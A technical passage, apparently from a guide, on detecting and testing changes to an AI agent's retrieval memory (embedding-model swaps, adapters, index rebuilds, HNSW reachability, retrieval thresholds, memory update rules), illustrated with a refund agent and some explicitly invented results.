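Google's *Gemini deprecations*, last updated on 1 June 2026, lists 14 July 2026 as the earliest possible shutdown date for gemini-embedding-001. Google promises to announce the exact date in advance. Its release notes up to 13 October record no shutdown of the model, and neither do the entries from 27 October to 3 December reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. The deprecations page covers only one of Google's two services. For the other, Google's cloud platform, Google Cloud's *model versions* lists the same model with no retirement date.

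Providers can retire an embedding model at short notice. Google announced the end of text-embedding-004 on 3 December 2025 and shut the model down 42 days later. An operator therefore needs to know, before any announcement, how long a full re-embedding and its tests would take. Once the old model is gone, the old index is almost useless for vector search, even if every stored vector is intact, because nobody can embed new queries for it.

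### A manifest for every index

A manifest is a short record of exactly how an operator produced the vectors in an index. The query software reads it before searching and stops if its own settings differ. This check would have caught the mismatch that could not be detected from the vector length.

| Field | Old index | New index |
|---|---|---|
| Model | gemini-embedding-001 | gemini-embedding-2 |
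| Vector length | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Query preparation | Purpose sent as a parameter | Prefix naming the task, then the query |
| Entry preparation | Purpose sent as a parameter | Title (or "none"), then the text |
| Texts per request | Several, one vector each | One |
| Normalisation | By Google | By Google |
| Similarity measure | Cosine | Cosine |
| Chunking rule | Version 3 | Version 3 |
| Reference vectors | Set 1 | Set 2 |

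*Model settings from Google's documentation; the other values are invented.*

An operator who hosts the embedding model has more to record. In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao and colleagues fixed a "contract" for each model they tested. It specified the prompt, the model's exact revision, the pooling rule (how the model combines token vectors into one), the end-of-text marker, and the side on which the software adds padding (filler that makes texts in a batch equally long). Changing any of these can change every vector while the model's name stays the same.

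The shop should attach the manifest's hash to each entry as well as to the whole index, because entries may come from different dates. But a manifest records only what the operator believes, so if a provider replaces the model without changing its name, the manifests will still match.

### Reference texts and silent changes by a provider

Providers sometimes answer requests for one model with another. On 8 October 2026, Google began routing requests for the language model gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. On 6 November, according to Releasebot's copy of the release notes, it began routing requests for the embedding model gemini-embedding-2-preview to gemini-embedding-2. Google states that the two embedding models share an embedding space, so existing entries don't need to be re-embedded. The change was announced and appears harmless, but a team that doesn't follow the release notes would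 not have known about it.

The shop can detect such changes with a fixed set of reference texts. It stores the texts' vectors once and recomputes them on a schedule. For each text, it measures the distance between the stored and new vectors as 1 minus their cosine similarity.

The limit on this distance depends on how much vectors vary when nothing has changed. The published evidence, including Wang and Tallent's repeated runs, is reassuring but comes from models that researchers ran themselves. Zhao and colleagues found that padding did not affect their vectors. A hosted service may send repeated calls to different machines or process a text alongside other customers' texts, either of which can alter the rounding. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much a hosted service's vectors vary, so each operator has to make one.

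The shop could embed 50 texts 20 times over a week, at different hours. If the largest distance between vectors of the same text is 0.0003, it might set the limit at 0.001. The exact limit matters little for detecting a replaced model, since vectors from an unrelated space would be at a distance near 1. Smaller changes, such as a new rule for shortening long texts, could produce distances just above the limit, in which case the shop should run its probe queries.

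The choice of texts determines what the check can detect. They should include one close to the input limit, one without a title, and some in each language the shop's customers use. The shop should embed some texts as queries and others as entries, so that it notices if a provider changes only one of the two. It should also compare the vectors' lengths, because a change in normalisation doesn't affect cosine similarity. Finally, it should send several texts in one request and count the vectors returned.

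Running the check more often reduces the number of entries that might need re-embedding after a failure. If the check runs every hour and fails at 15:00, only entries written since the last successful check at 14:00 are suspect. With a weekly check, the shop might have to re-embed a week of entries.

### An index with vectors from two models

An index can end up with vectors from two models if a re-embedding job stops halfway, a provider changes its model without notice, or a team switches the model for queries and new entries without re-embedding the old ones. Suppose the shop makes that last change on 1 April. A new query scores normally against entries written since then and near zero against older ones, so the agent effectively loses everything it knew before April, including entry A from January. A common quick test, writing an entry and then searching for it, would still pass because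 the new model embeds both the entry and the query.

The simplest check is to count entries by manifest hash. More than one hash means the index is mixed. The count can't reveal a silent change by the provider, so the shop should also re-embed a random sample of stored texts and compare the results with the stored vectors. Correct vectors will be at a distance near 0 and wrong ones probably near 1. If 1% of the entries are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance is 26%, and in a memory of a few thousand entries it is easier to check them all.

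Another check is self-retrieval, in which the operator embeds each entry's text as a new entry, searches for it and expects the same entry to come first. Every model that Zhao and colleagues used passed this test. A failure in a memory in use can have other causes, such as a duplicate entry or an approximate search that missed the right entry. Comparing stored and fresh vectors avoids this problem because it involves no search.

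During a gradual switch, the memory can hold vectors from both models if each model's vectors are in a separate index. The software then has to embed each query with both models and search each index with the vector from the same model. It can merge the two lists of results by rank, but not by score, or rescore all the candidates with one model.

### Translating queries for the old index

Some teams want to use a new model before they have re-embedded everything. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, proposes a small function that translates each new query vector into the old space, so that the old index can still answer it. The operator embeds a sample of texts with the new model and pairs each new vector $b_j$ with the old vector $a_j$ of the same text. Training then looks for a function $g$ that makes the average squared error over the $n$ pairs as small as possible:

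$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert g(b_j) - a_j\rVert^2$$

The simplest version allows only a rotation or reflection, written as an orthogonal matrix $R$. If the columns of $A$ are the old vectors and the columns of $B$ are the new ones, the task is to minimise $\lVert A - RB\rVert^2$, which is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert A - RB\rVert^2 = \lVert A\rVert^2 + \lVert B\rVert^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top A B^\top),$$

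where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on $R$, so the best $R$ makes that trace as large as possible. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits $AB^\top$ into $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace then equals $\mathrm{tr}(V^\top R^\top U\,\Sigma)$. The matrix $V^\top R^\top U$ is also orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when it is the identity matrix. That gives

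$$R = UV^\top.$$

If the new space were just the old one rotated by 90 degrees, this solution would rotate every query back exactly. Real models also differ in which texts they place close together, and no rotation can undo that. Vejendla therefore also tested two more flexible functions, a low-rank affine map (a restricted linear map with a shift) and a small neural network that adds a correction to the vector.

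The main tests simulated an upgrade from MiniLM to MPNet, both widely used embedding models, on three datasets. Each dataset had a million texts in its database, 20,000 training pairs and 10,000 queries. The table shows recall@10 as a fraction of what the new model achieves after a full re-embedding.

| Dataset | No adapter | Procrustes | Low-rank affine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 0.652 | 0.974 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
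| DBpedia-14 | 0.589 | 0.968 | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| Emotion | 0.723 | 0.953 | 0.967 | 0.984 |

*Source: Vejendla.*

The figures without an adapter are surprisingly high for two separately trained models. In a harder test, Vejendla used a random linear layer to expand 300-number vectors from GloVe, an older method, to MPNet's 768. The random layer should have destroyed any match between coordinates, and ten texts chosen at random from a million would almost never include a relevant one. Yet queries without an adapter still achieved 21% of full recall, and the best adapter achieved 72%. Vejendla doesn't explain the 21%, or how the main test compared MiniLM's vectors with MPNet's longer ones, so an operator can't safely assume that a mismatched index will keep 60% of its recall.

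The training target also limits what an adapter can achieve. A perfect adapter would turn each query into the vector that the old model would have produced, so the search would return the same results as with the old model. An imperfect adapter might occasionally do better, but it isn't trained to. If the old model is still running, the shop could use it directly instead of an adapter.

### The old model as the baseline

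This is the main objection that Zhao and colleagues raise. Adapter studies report how close an adapter comes to the new model, but an operator who hasn't finished re-embedding can simply keep using the old one. An adapter is worth deploying only if it beats the old model. Their upgrade on a million web passages, mentioned earlier, replaced MiniLM with a model called bge-base. Given the two models' recall@10, an adapter would need to retain at least

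$$\frac{0.8335}{0.8805} = 94.7\%$$

of the new model's recall to be as good as no change at all. The Procrustes adapter retained 46.8%, and the best of five kinds of adapter retained 64%. Deploying that best adapter would have lowered recall from about 0.83 to 0.56.

The bar rises as the two models become more alike, so a high percentage can still mean a loss.

| Upgrade | Old model's recall | New model's recall | Needed to match the old model | Best adapter | Best adapter minus old model |
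|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM to bge-base | 0.8335 | 0.8805 | 94.7% | 64% | −0.272 |
| bge-small to bge-base | 0.8652 | 0.8805 | 98.3% | 78% | −0.180 |
| bge-base to Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.8805 | 0.9069 | 97.1% | 86% | −0.101 |
| CodeSage small to base (source code) | 0.9894 | 0.9902 | 99.9% | 99% | −0.012 |

*Source: Zhao and colleagues; percentages in the fourth column calculated from their recall figures.*

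Zhao and colleagues compared adapters on 15 model pairs. An adapter beat the old model on only one pair, a small and a large version of Qwen3-Embedding. The gain was at most 0.0044, less than the 0.005 they had set in advance as the smallest difference worth counting.

The two papers measure different things. Vejendla's queries are documents held out from the same datasets as the stored texts, and a result counts as relevant if it is among the new model's own ten nearest neighbours. By that definition, the new model's results are always perfect, so the measure can't show whether the new model is better than the old one. Vejendla also doesn't report the old model's score on the same scale. Most of Zhao and colleagues' tests use real search queries from MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, with relevance judgements made by people, which don't depend on either embedding model.

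The choice of queries may also matter, because search queries are usually much shorter than documents and an adapter trained on documents could fit them badly. But Zhao and colleagues also trained adapters on pairs of queries, and the table gives the best result from any training set. The papers used different model pairs, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the measurements. On CodeSage, Zhao and colleagues' adapters reached the range that Vejendla reports, so a faulty reimplementation is less likely to explain the gap.

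Their relevance judgements come from MS MARCO, which has about one judged passage per query, so a correct passage that nobody judged counts as a miss. This could distort the smallest differences in the table but probably not a loss of 0.27. The refund agent's search is closer to their tests than to Vejendla's, because its queries are short requests and a person can say which rule is correct.

An adapter makes more sense if the provider has already shut down the old model. Until re-embedding finishes, the alternative is keyword search or no search, and even 64% of the new model's recall may be an improvement. Vejendla warns that nobody can train an adapter as described once the old model is unavailable. But the training pairs come from stored entries, so an operator who kept the original texts with their old vectors should already have the old vector for every pair.

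### Rebuilding or re-embedding as queries arrive

The standard way to change models is a blue–green rebuild. The operator keeps the old index in service, builds a second one with the new model, tests it and then switches traffic to it. Users get the old model's quality until the switch, and the operator has to store both indexes and write each new entry to both until then.

Window re-ranking reaches the new model's retrieval quality sooner than a rebuild does. For each query, the old index supplies a window of candidates, perhaps 50. The new model embeds any candidates that don't yet have a new vector and ranks the whole window, while a background job embeds the remaining entries. In Zhao and colleagues' upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, recall with this method averaged within 0.0023 of the new model's. By the end of the test queries, the method had embedded 26.4% of the corpus. A rebuild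 running at the same background speed had embedded only 3% and was still returning the old model's results.

This slows answers. Embedding 50 passages took between 31 and 187 milliseconds on one graphics processor, depending on the model, and a query could wait up to another 665 milliseconds behind a background batch. The method also needs both models for every query, and it can't find a relevant entry that the old model didn't place in the window. With a window of 25, recall was just over 0.01 below the new model's, but the method had embedded only about 15% of the corpus.

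An operator can estimate the work in advance from the old index alone. If the corpus has $N$ entries, each window holds $K'$ of them and $m$ queries arrive independently, the expected share of the corpus that needs a new vector is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{K'}{N}\right)^m.$$

The true share is lower than the formula's estimate because popular entries appear in many windows. For a million passages, 6,980 queries and windows of 50 passages, the formula gives 29.5%, while the actual windows covered 25.4% to 26.5%.

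By the same formula, there is little to gain with a small memory. After only 500 queries with windows of 50, up to 98.5% of the shop's 6,000 entries could need new vectors. Zhao and colleagues saw this in their source code collection, where 43,730 queries touched all 45,773 functions.

All of these methods still require re-embedding all $N$ entries, because the operator can retire the old index only when every entry has a new vector. An adapter or a window affects when the operator does this work and how good the results are in the meantime. An operator who never finishes has to maintain the old index indefinitely and, if using window re-ranking, keep relying on the old model.

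Vejendla agrees that adapters only postpone the work but puts the saving at more than a hundredfold, based on an estimate of 100 GPU-hours to re-embed and index a million texts. Elsewhere, the same paper estimates that embedding a million texts takes half an hour to an hour. At that rate, the shop's 6,000 entries would take 11 to 22 seconds. Rebuilding without an adapter is the better choice for a memory this small, and the testing will take far longer than the embedding.

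### A test plan for the refund agent's switch

A newer model isn't always an improvement. In two of the 15 pairs in Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, recall changed by less than 0.001 in either direction. The shop should therefore first compare the two models on its own labelled queries. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, about 250 judged queries were enough to reach the right decision when recall differed by at least 0.021, but smaller differences sometimes needed 2,000 or more. The comparison should use the whole memory, because a sample can understate or overstate the gain. In one upgrade, the gain was 0.032 on a million passages and 0.055 on the full 8.8 million, while in another it fell from 0.015 to 0.010.

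The shop then builds the second index and tests it in stages, starting with the cheapest.

| Stage | What the shop does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Build checks | Count entries, compare manifests, compare stored vectors with fresh ones | All 6,000 entries pass |
| Probes | Run the fixed queries on both indexes | For the $300 refund, B comes first instead of A |
| Shadow retrieval | Search both indexes for a week of live queries, but deliver only the old results | The top entry differs for 240 of 2,000 queries, 6 of them about payments |
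| Behaviour test | Run test cases on both snapshots and measure excess answer churn | The agent approves the $300 refund |

*Invented results.*

The build checks pass because this rebuild is technically correct, but the probe finds the fault with two searches, before the shop has paid for 800 agent runs. The shop should then delete entry B from both indexes and run the probes again before moving on.

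Shadow retrieval covers questions nobody thought to include among the probes. A person who knows the rules can review the six payment queries first and then a sample of the other 234. The software has to log the new results without updating any access times, and if the new model belongs to another company, the shop must be allowed to send customers' messages to that company. Shadow retrieval is less informative about long runs, because the agent forms its later queries after reading the old index's results and might search for something else with the new index. The behaviour test avoids this problem by letting each snapshot complete its own runs.

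When the shop switches to the new embedding model, it should change the query model and the index in one step, through a single setting that points to the new manifest. If it starts with a small share of customers, each conversation should stay on one snapshot. Reference texts for the new model should be in place before the switch.

Keeping the old index lets the shop go back, but only if that index stays current. The software has to add every new entry to both indexes, using each index's own embedding model, and apply every deletion to both. If the shop had deleted B from the new index only, returning to the old one would have restored the superseded rule. Running a few queries through the complete old setup before the switch would show whether the old model, its text preparation and its index still work together.

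Going back to the old model does not remove the entries the agent wrote in the meantime. If the agent wrongly approved refunds for a week, its notes about those approvals are now in both indexes, and the old model may retrieve them as precedents. The shop has to review the entries written since the switch, which it can find through the decision log.

Operators should keep the old index available for as long as mistakes take to surface. In the shop's log, a review in May found the error in a refund paid on 9 April, so two months would be a sensible minimum. A provider could cut that period short by retiring the old model with too little notice, such as the 42 days Google gave for text-embedding-004. An operator that needs to be certain it can return to the old index can run its own embedding model and store a copy of the model with the index.

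## Checking changes to the corpus, index and retrieval settings

An operator may keep the same embedding model for a year, but an agent can add entries every few minutes. Each deletion also alters the index, and anyone with access can edit a retrieval setting in seconds. These changes leave the stored vectors as they were, so checking the manifest and the reference texts won't detect them. The probe queries still can, and some checks that take less work to run help detect particular kinds of change.

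### New entries that displace old ones

A new entry pushes the entry at rank k out of the top-k when it scores higher. Agents that record their own work write many such entries, because a note about a past request often resembles the next request more closely than the rule does. Suppose the shop has deleted entry B and switched to the new embedding model, so A scores 0.77 for a $300 refund. The agent then stores a note, "Customer asked for a $300 refund and received it." If the note scores 0.84, the agent receives it instead of A and may take it as permission.

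The shop can check for this before it adds an entry. It already has the score at rank k for every probe, so it only needs to compare the new entry's vector with each probe's vector. For 500 new entries and 200 probes, that is 100,000 comparisons, which take less than a second. If a new entry would enter the results of a high-stakes probe, a person can check whether the required entry would still be in them.

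After the entry is in memory, the shop can monitor how often it is retrieved. *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents* (2026) measures this as the share of past retrievals that included the entry. A note whose share rises from 0 to 0.3 within a week is taking places from other entries. That may be harmless, since an entry about refunds would also have a high share if many customers asked about them. The paper therefore multiplies the chance that an entry is retrieved by the chance that a retrieved entry doesn't answer the query. To estimate the second chance, someone has to judge a sample of retrievals.

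### Subject matter the embedding model represents badly

Retrieval can also miss new documents that the agent needs. In *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) give the example of Willow, the name of both a Google quantum chip and a Taylor Swift song. If someone asks how Willow works, an embedding model trained before the chip existed might match the question to pages about the song. Their method, GradNormIR, tries to flag new documents that the model might miss, before anyone indexes them or asks about them.

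Without any real queries, GradNormIR uses each new document $d$ as a query. It embeds $d$ with a random 2% of its internal representation set to zero and finds the closest other documents in the new collection. It treats the eight closest as matches. For each match, it picks four documents that resemble the match but are not among the close neighbours of $d$, and treats them as non-matches. For match $i$, it then computes a loss commonly used to train embedding models:

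$$\mathcal{L}_i = \ln\left(1 + \frac{b_{i1} + b_{i2} + b_{i3} + b_{i4}}{a_i}\right)$$

Here $a_i = \exp(s/\tau)$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity between $d$ and the match and $\tau$ is a constant. The terms $b_{i1}$ to $b_{i4}$ are the same quantity for the four non-matches. The loss is small when $d$ is much closer to its match than to the non-matches. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to each of the model's weights, and the document's score is the average length of this gradient:

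$$G(d) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i\rVert_2$$

A high score suggests that the model does not place the document stably among its neighbours. GradNormIR flags a document if its score exceeds the average for 3,000 documents from Natural Questions, a dataset used to train every model tested. It flags a whole corpus if more than half of its documents exceed that average.

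Ko and colleagues tested four embedding models on ten datasets from BEIR, a retrieval benchmark that covers many subjects. If GradNormIR's flags are right, relevant queries should retrieve flagged documents less often than others. On average, the share of relevant queries that retrieved a document in the top 100 was about 4 to 8 percentage points lower for flagged documents than for all documents. The difference was clearest for the BGE model on DBpedia, where the share was 59.7% for all documents and 31.5% for flagged ones. For another model, E5, DBpedia accounted for about 60% of the total difference across the ten datasets. On a set of scientific claims, queries retrieved every document flagged for BGE. A flag is therefore a reason to test a document, but it doesn't mean that retrieval will fail. An agent usually receives only five or ten entries, so a document at rank 60 would count as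 found in this test but wouldn't reach the agent.

In another experiment, the ten datasets arrived one after another, and each search covered all the datasets that had arrived. Without retraining, recall fell to about 80% of what a model trained separately for each dataset achieved, while most retrained models stayed near 90%. From the sixth dataset onwards, a model retrained only on flagged datasets (six of the ten) did better than one retrained on all of them, but the experiment tested only one order of datasets. Recall tended to fall with every strategy because each new dataset added more wrong documents that could outrank the right ones.

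GradNormIR needs access to the embedding model's weights, so the shop can't use it with a hosted model. Staff could instead write 20 questions about the new material in customers' own words and run them before the documents go live. This would probably work better than having a language model write a question about each new document and checking whether the search finds it. Ko and colleagues tested a version of that method, and it did poorly. With at least two of the four embedding models, the documents it flagged were slightly easier to find than average. Ko and colleagues suggest that the language model may also have lacked knowledge of the subject.

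### Old questions on a new corpus

The shop also has to decide whether its old probes are still useful. In the comparison of LangChain documentation from 2024 and 2025, the old questions remained much more usable than the old labels. The main repository shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628, yet the recall of one of the best embedding models fell only from 0.432 to 0.424. Keyword search declined more, with the share of needed facts in its top 20 results falling from 57.6% to 48.9%. For one question about an import error, Kuissi and colleagues counted 12 relevant documents in 2024, 11 of them in the main repository, and 26 in 2025, spread over six repositories.

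These results rest on new relevance judgements for each snapshot, not on the old labels. All the questions date from before the 2025 snapshot, so they can't test how well retrieval works for subjects that appeared later. A system can keep passing an old test set while failing on newer material. *RAGOps* (2025), a guide to running retrieval systems, recommends adding test sets for new data and continuing to run the existing ones.

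### How a graph index loses entries

An entry can be in memory with the right text and vector and still never come up in a search. In an HNSW graph, a search can reach an entry only if another reachable entry links to it, and each entry stores its outgoing links but not its incoming ones.

Suppose only entry D links to entry A in the index. When the agent deletes D, the index software marks it as deleted and later reuses its place for a new entry. The software then chooses new links for D's former neighbours from the candidates around them. If neither they nor the new entry links to A, no search can reach A unless every search starts there. Counting the stored entries or re-embedding A would not reveal the problem, because the count is still correct and the new vector matches the one in the index.

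*Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) measured this loss on a collection of image vectors. Each round deleted a random 5% of the vectors and reinserted them. After about 3,000 rounds, 3% to 4% of the vectors were unreachable and recall had fallen by about 3%. Searching more candidates did not restore recall, because no path led to the missing vectors.

Few agents would cause that much turnover. The experiment replaced the equivalent of the whole collection 150 times, and a shop that rewrote 20 of its 6,000 entries a day would take more than 120 years to do the same. Xiao and colleagues also never deleted a vector that was already unreachable, but a real system might delete one and reinsert it with new links. The shop is therefore unlikely to lose 3% of its memory, but losing entry A alone would be enough to cause wrong refunds.

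Developers have since tried several ways to handle deletions, and *MERIT* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the main compromises. A system can leave deleted entries in the graph and hide them from results, but searches then waste effort on them. It can put new entries in separate segments, which it must search together and eventually merge. It can also rebuild the graph periodically, which takes extra computing power and may slow searches. Other systems repair the graph at each deletion. MERIT searches for the deleted vector to find entries that linked to it, joins the surrounding entries with new links, and uses version numbers to disable any old links it missed.

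Repairs of this kind differ in quality. The table shows three methods after the deletion of half of a million image vectors.

| Repair method | Reachable before | Reachable after | Recall@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolverine | 99.22% | 91.68% | 0.890 |
| IP-Vamana | 98.65% | 97.70% | 0.972 |
| MERIT | 99.22% | 97.90% | 0.972 |

*Source: Wu and colleagues.*

About 1% of the vectors were unreachable even before the deletions. The results also depend heavily on the data. On another image collection, Wolverine's recall fell only from 0.996 to 0.988 after the same share of deletions. Wu and colleagues both developed and tested MERIT, using vectors for images, music and single words, so it could perform differently on an agent's memory.

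Deleting entries without adding new ones may be particularly risky. *Efficient and Effective In-place Graph-based Vector Index Updates* (2026) reports that recall fell when entries were only deleted, even when a full scan of the index repaired the links, and concludes that insertions help keep the graph connected. An operator who removes a large batch of entries, for example after a privacy request, should therefore rebuild the index or at least test it.

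The test compares approximate search with exact search over the same vectors:

$$\text{index recall@}k = \frac{|\text{approximate top-}k \,\cap\, \text{exact top-}k|}{k}$$

Any difference not caused by tied scores comes from the index. The shop can run this comparison on its probes and on a few hundred recent queries each week. The average can stay high even when a single entry is missing, so the shop should also run the self-retrieval check with every stored vector. For each failure, an exact search shows whether a duplicate took the entry's place or the index lost it.

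For a small memory, it is simpler to always use exact search. The design of *CALMem* (2026), a memory system for conversational assistants, uses exact search and treats it as fast enough for up to about 100,000 stored chunks. Searching the shop's 6,000 entries would take about 18 million multiplications per query, which an ordinary processor can do in a few milliseconds.

### Settings that decide what the agent receives

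A change to the retrieval policy can affect every query at once. The table lists the likely effect of each kind of change and a probe that would show it.

| Change | Likely effect | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Larger k | More useful entries, but also more contradictory ones | Questions with a forbidden entry just below the old cut |
| Higher minimum score | Fewer entries, and sometimes none | Number of entries delivered, and number of empty results |
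| New filter | Loss of entries with missing or wrong metadata | Questions whose required entry has no date, or one near the limit |
| Stronger recency weight | Recent notes outrank older rules that still apply | The usual probes, run with the clock set forward |
| New reranker | The same candidates in a different order | Comparison of the lists before and after reordering |
| Different chunking | Separation of rules from their exceptions | Questions that need both parts |
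| Query rewriting | Loss of amounts or names from the query | Probes that start from the customer's message |

The last probe matters because a saved query text enters the system after the rewriting step and would miss a fault there.

If the operator replaces the embedding model but keeps the old minimum score, the system can drop entries that used to pass. Suppose the shop's policy requires a score of at least 0.80. Entry A scored 0.82 with the old model but scores 0.77 with the new one, so the system drops it without reporting an error. The shop has deleted B in all four cases below.

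| | No minimum score | Minimum score of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | A delivered | A delivered |
| New model | A delivered | Nothing delivered |

*Invented results.*

The agent then has to decide on a $300 refund without any rule. A probe that checks only the ranking would pass, because A still ranks first. The shop has to check what the agent receives after every step of the policy.

The same threshold can be strict with one embedding model and lax with another. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) applied a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8 to pairs of sentences, and one model accepted 17.5% of the pairs while another accepted 84.5%. Across six models, the share of accepted pairs that really matched ranged from 29.0% to 73.4%. Using labelled pairs to convert each model's scores to a common scale raised and narrowed this range to 78.9–85.9%. Each time the shop changes its embedding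 model, it could convert the scores in the same way or use its labelled probes to choose a new threshold.

A fixed threshold can also let through more entries as the memory grows. With a minimum of 0.7, the system in *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) retrieved more entries per query as it accumulated experience. A policy with a threshold but no limit on k would therefore send the language model longer and longer inputs.

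Retrieving more entries (a higher k) usually helps at first. In *MINTEval* (2026), a benchmark for memory under conflicting information, average performance rose sharply between k = 1 and k = 5 and then levelled off. *MemRole* (2026), which tests agents that play fictional characters, varied k while keeping the model, cases and ranking fixed. Its dialogue score rose by 3.18 points from k = 0 to k = 5 and by another 0.61 at k = 10, but all three of its measures got worse at k = 20. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025), however, found that a larger k generally improved performance on most tasks. These results may differ partly because low scores can have different causes. In *MemFail* (2026), a larger k helped where the search often missed the right entry but did little where the stored summaries were faulty.

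The effect of a recency weight can change from day to day without anyone editing a setting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical formula:

$$\text{score}(m) = \alpha \cdot \text{similarity}(q, m) + (1-\alpha)\, e^{-\lambda \Delta t}$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time since the system last accessed entry $m$. Suppose $\alpha = 0.8$, $\lambda = 0.01$ per day, and no customer has asked for a large refund in 90 days. Entry A, with a similarity of 0.77, scores $0.616 + 0.081 = 0.697$. A note from yesterday with a similarity of 0.70 scores $0.560 + 0.198 = 0.758$ and ranks above A. If the agent had used A yesterday, A would have scored 0.814. The rules that customers rarely ask about are therefore the most likely to disappear from the results. Running the probes with the clock set 30, 90 and 365 days ahead would show when they will disappear.

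Evidence on the value of recency weights is mixed. In *LiCoMemory* (2025), removing time weighting from the memory system lowered its two scores on questions about updated facts from 80.8 and 85.1 to 51.9 and 57.0. In *Caching for the Future* (2026), removing decay that varies by memory type changed average accuracy by at most 1.3 points. Recency weights probably help most when new entries correct old ones, and they do harm when an old rule still applies.

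Comparing entry identifiers can overstate a change or miss it. After rechunking, every entry may have a new identifier, so the overlap with the old results could be zero even if the agent receives the same sentences. The shop should compare passages by their position in the source document instead. If the software presents the same entries differently, the identifiers stay the same, so the shop has to compare the delivered text to notice the change. In *RaMem* (2026), removing the surrounding context from retrieved memories at the answering step left the retrieval measures unchanged but made the answers worse.

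### Rules for adding and deleting memories

Changes to the rules for what the agent stores take effect more slowly than changes to a threshold, but their effects can be larger. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared four such rules on three agents. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each agent retrieved similar past tasks, with their results, as examples to follow.

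| Rule for adding a finished task | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add only results that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

*Share of tasks done correctly. Source: Xiong and colleagues.*

Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a tendency they call experience-following. The more closely a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. Good examples therefore improve later work, but the agent also copies bad ones and may store the copies as new examples. To test this on the driving agent, they replaced the stored results with correct ones. The agent improved immediately, and its advantage grew over time under the two looser rules, which suggests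 that errors had been building up in memory.

The strictest rule requires known answers, which an operator rarely has for live tasks. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents. For the network agent, the first three rules differ by less than a point on 1,200 cases, which could be due to chance.

Deletion rules also depend on good judgement. One rule removed examples that had led to poor results. It raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when results were judged against known answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them. A simpler rule removed examples that the agent rarely retrieved. It shrank the memories by 60% to 85% and reduced accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

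An average can hide the loss of a rule that is rarely needed but important. In *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026), an ordinary fact that is never retrieved disappears after 46 turns of conversation, while one retrieved ten times lasts for 206. A shop whose agent forgets this way could lose its gift-card rule long before Christmas. The paper's system exempts core facts about the user from decay, and the shop should do the same for rules about payments. The shop also has to exclude probe searches from the retrieval counts. Otherwise its daily probes would preserve the entries they test and continue to pass while untested entries disappeared.

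A better search can't recover a deleted entry. Huang (2026), in *What Should an Agent Remember?*, gave ten facts to a simulated memory that kept only the last five. The search always found a fact followed by no more than two others, found 58.5% of those followed by three to five, and found none of the older ones. All 319 failures in 600 queries happened because the memory had dropped the fact. Replacing simple word matching with an embedding model made no difference in this artificial test. On real text, the embedding model found slightly more, but never a fact that the memory had dropped. When a probe fails, the shop should first look up the required entry by its identifier, which takes one step and shows whether the fault is in storage or in the search.

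Some agents also merge and rewrite their entries as they go. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 turn solved visual puzzles into general lessons, with correct solutions available throughout. Across ten runs on 33 puzzles, accuracy was 55.1% after one pass of updates and 38.5% after ten, compared with 58.5% without memory. The model could solve these puzzles without memory, which favours the no-memory figure but doesn't explain the fall between the first and tenth passes. On a set of 19 puzzles, writing all the lessons in a single update avoided the loss, so the repeated rewriting seems to be the cause.

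Newer models showed a similar pattern when they managed their own memory over 400 steps. GPT-5.5 peaked at 80% and ended at 68%, below its 78% without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 peaked at 58% and ended at 48%, still above its 40% without memory. These figures probably overstate the declines somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues measured them from each model's best result. They recommend keeping the original records and summarising only when there is a reason to. A single test soon after a new rewriting rule takes effect could miss a later decline because memory may still be improving, so operators need to keep testing over many updates.

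### Shadow retrieval

Shadow retrieval, which the shop used for its new embedding model, also works for any change to the index or retrieval settings. The shop runs logged queries under the old and new settings on the same frozen copy of the memory and compares the text that the agent would receive. *AIM* (2026), a system that manages indexes in SQL databases, similarly replays production traffic on a temporary copy of a database to catch harmful changes.

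The first run should repeat the old settings, to measure how much results vary when nothing has changed. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) replayed 147 logged database queries on an unchanged corpus, and 144 returned the same rows. The other three had ties at the cut-off. These were not vector searches, but duplicate memory entries can cause ties in those too.

The shop then tests a minimum score and a recency weight on its 2,000 logged queries, first separately and then together.

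| Settings | Queries with different delivered text | Payment queries that lost a required entry |
|---|---|---|
| Old settings, repeated | 2 | 0 |
| Minimum score only | 310 | 4 |
| Recency weight only | 95 | 1 |
| Both | 430 | 7 |

*Invented results.*

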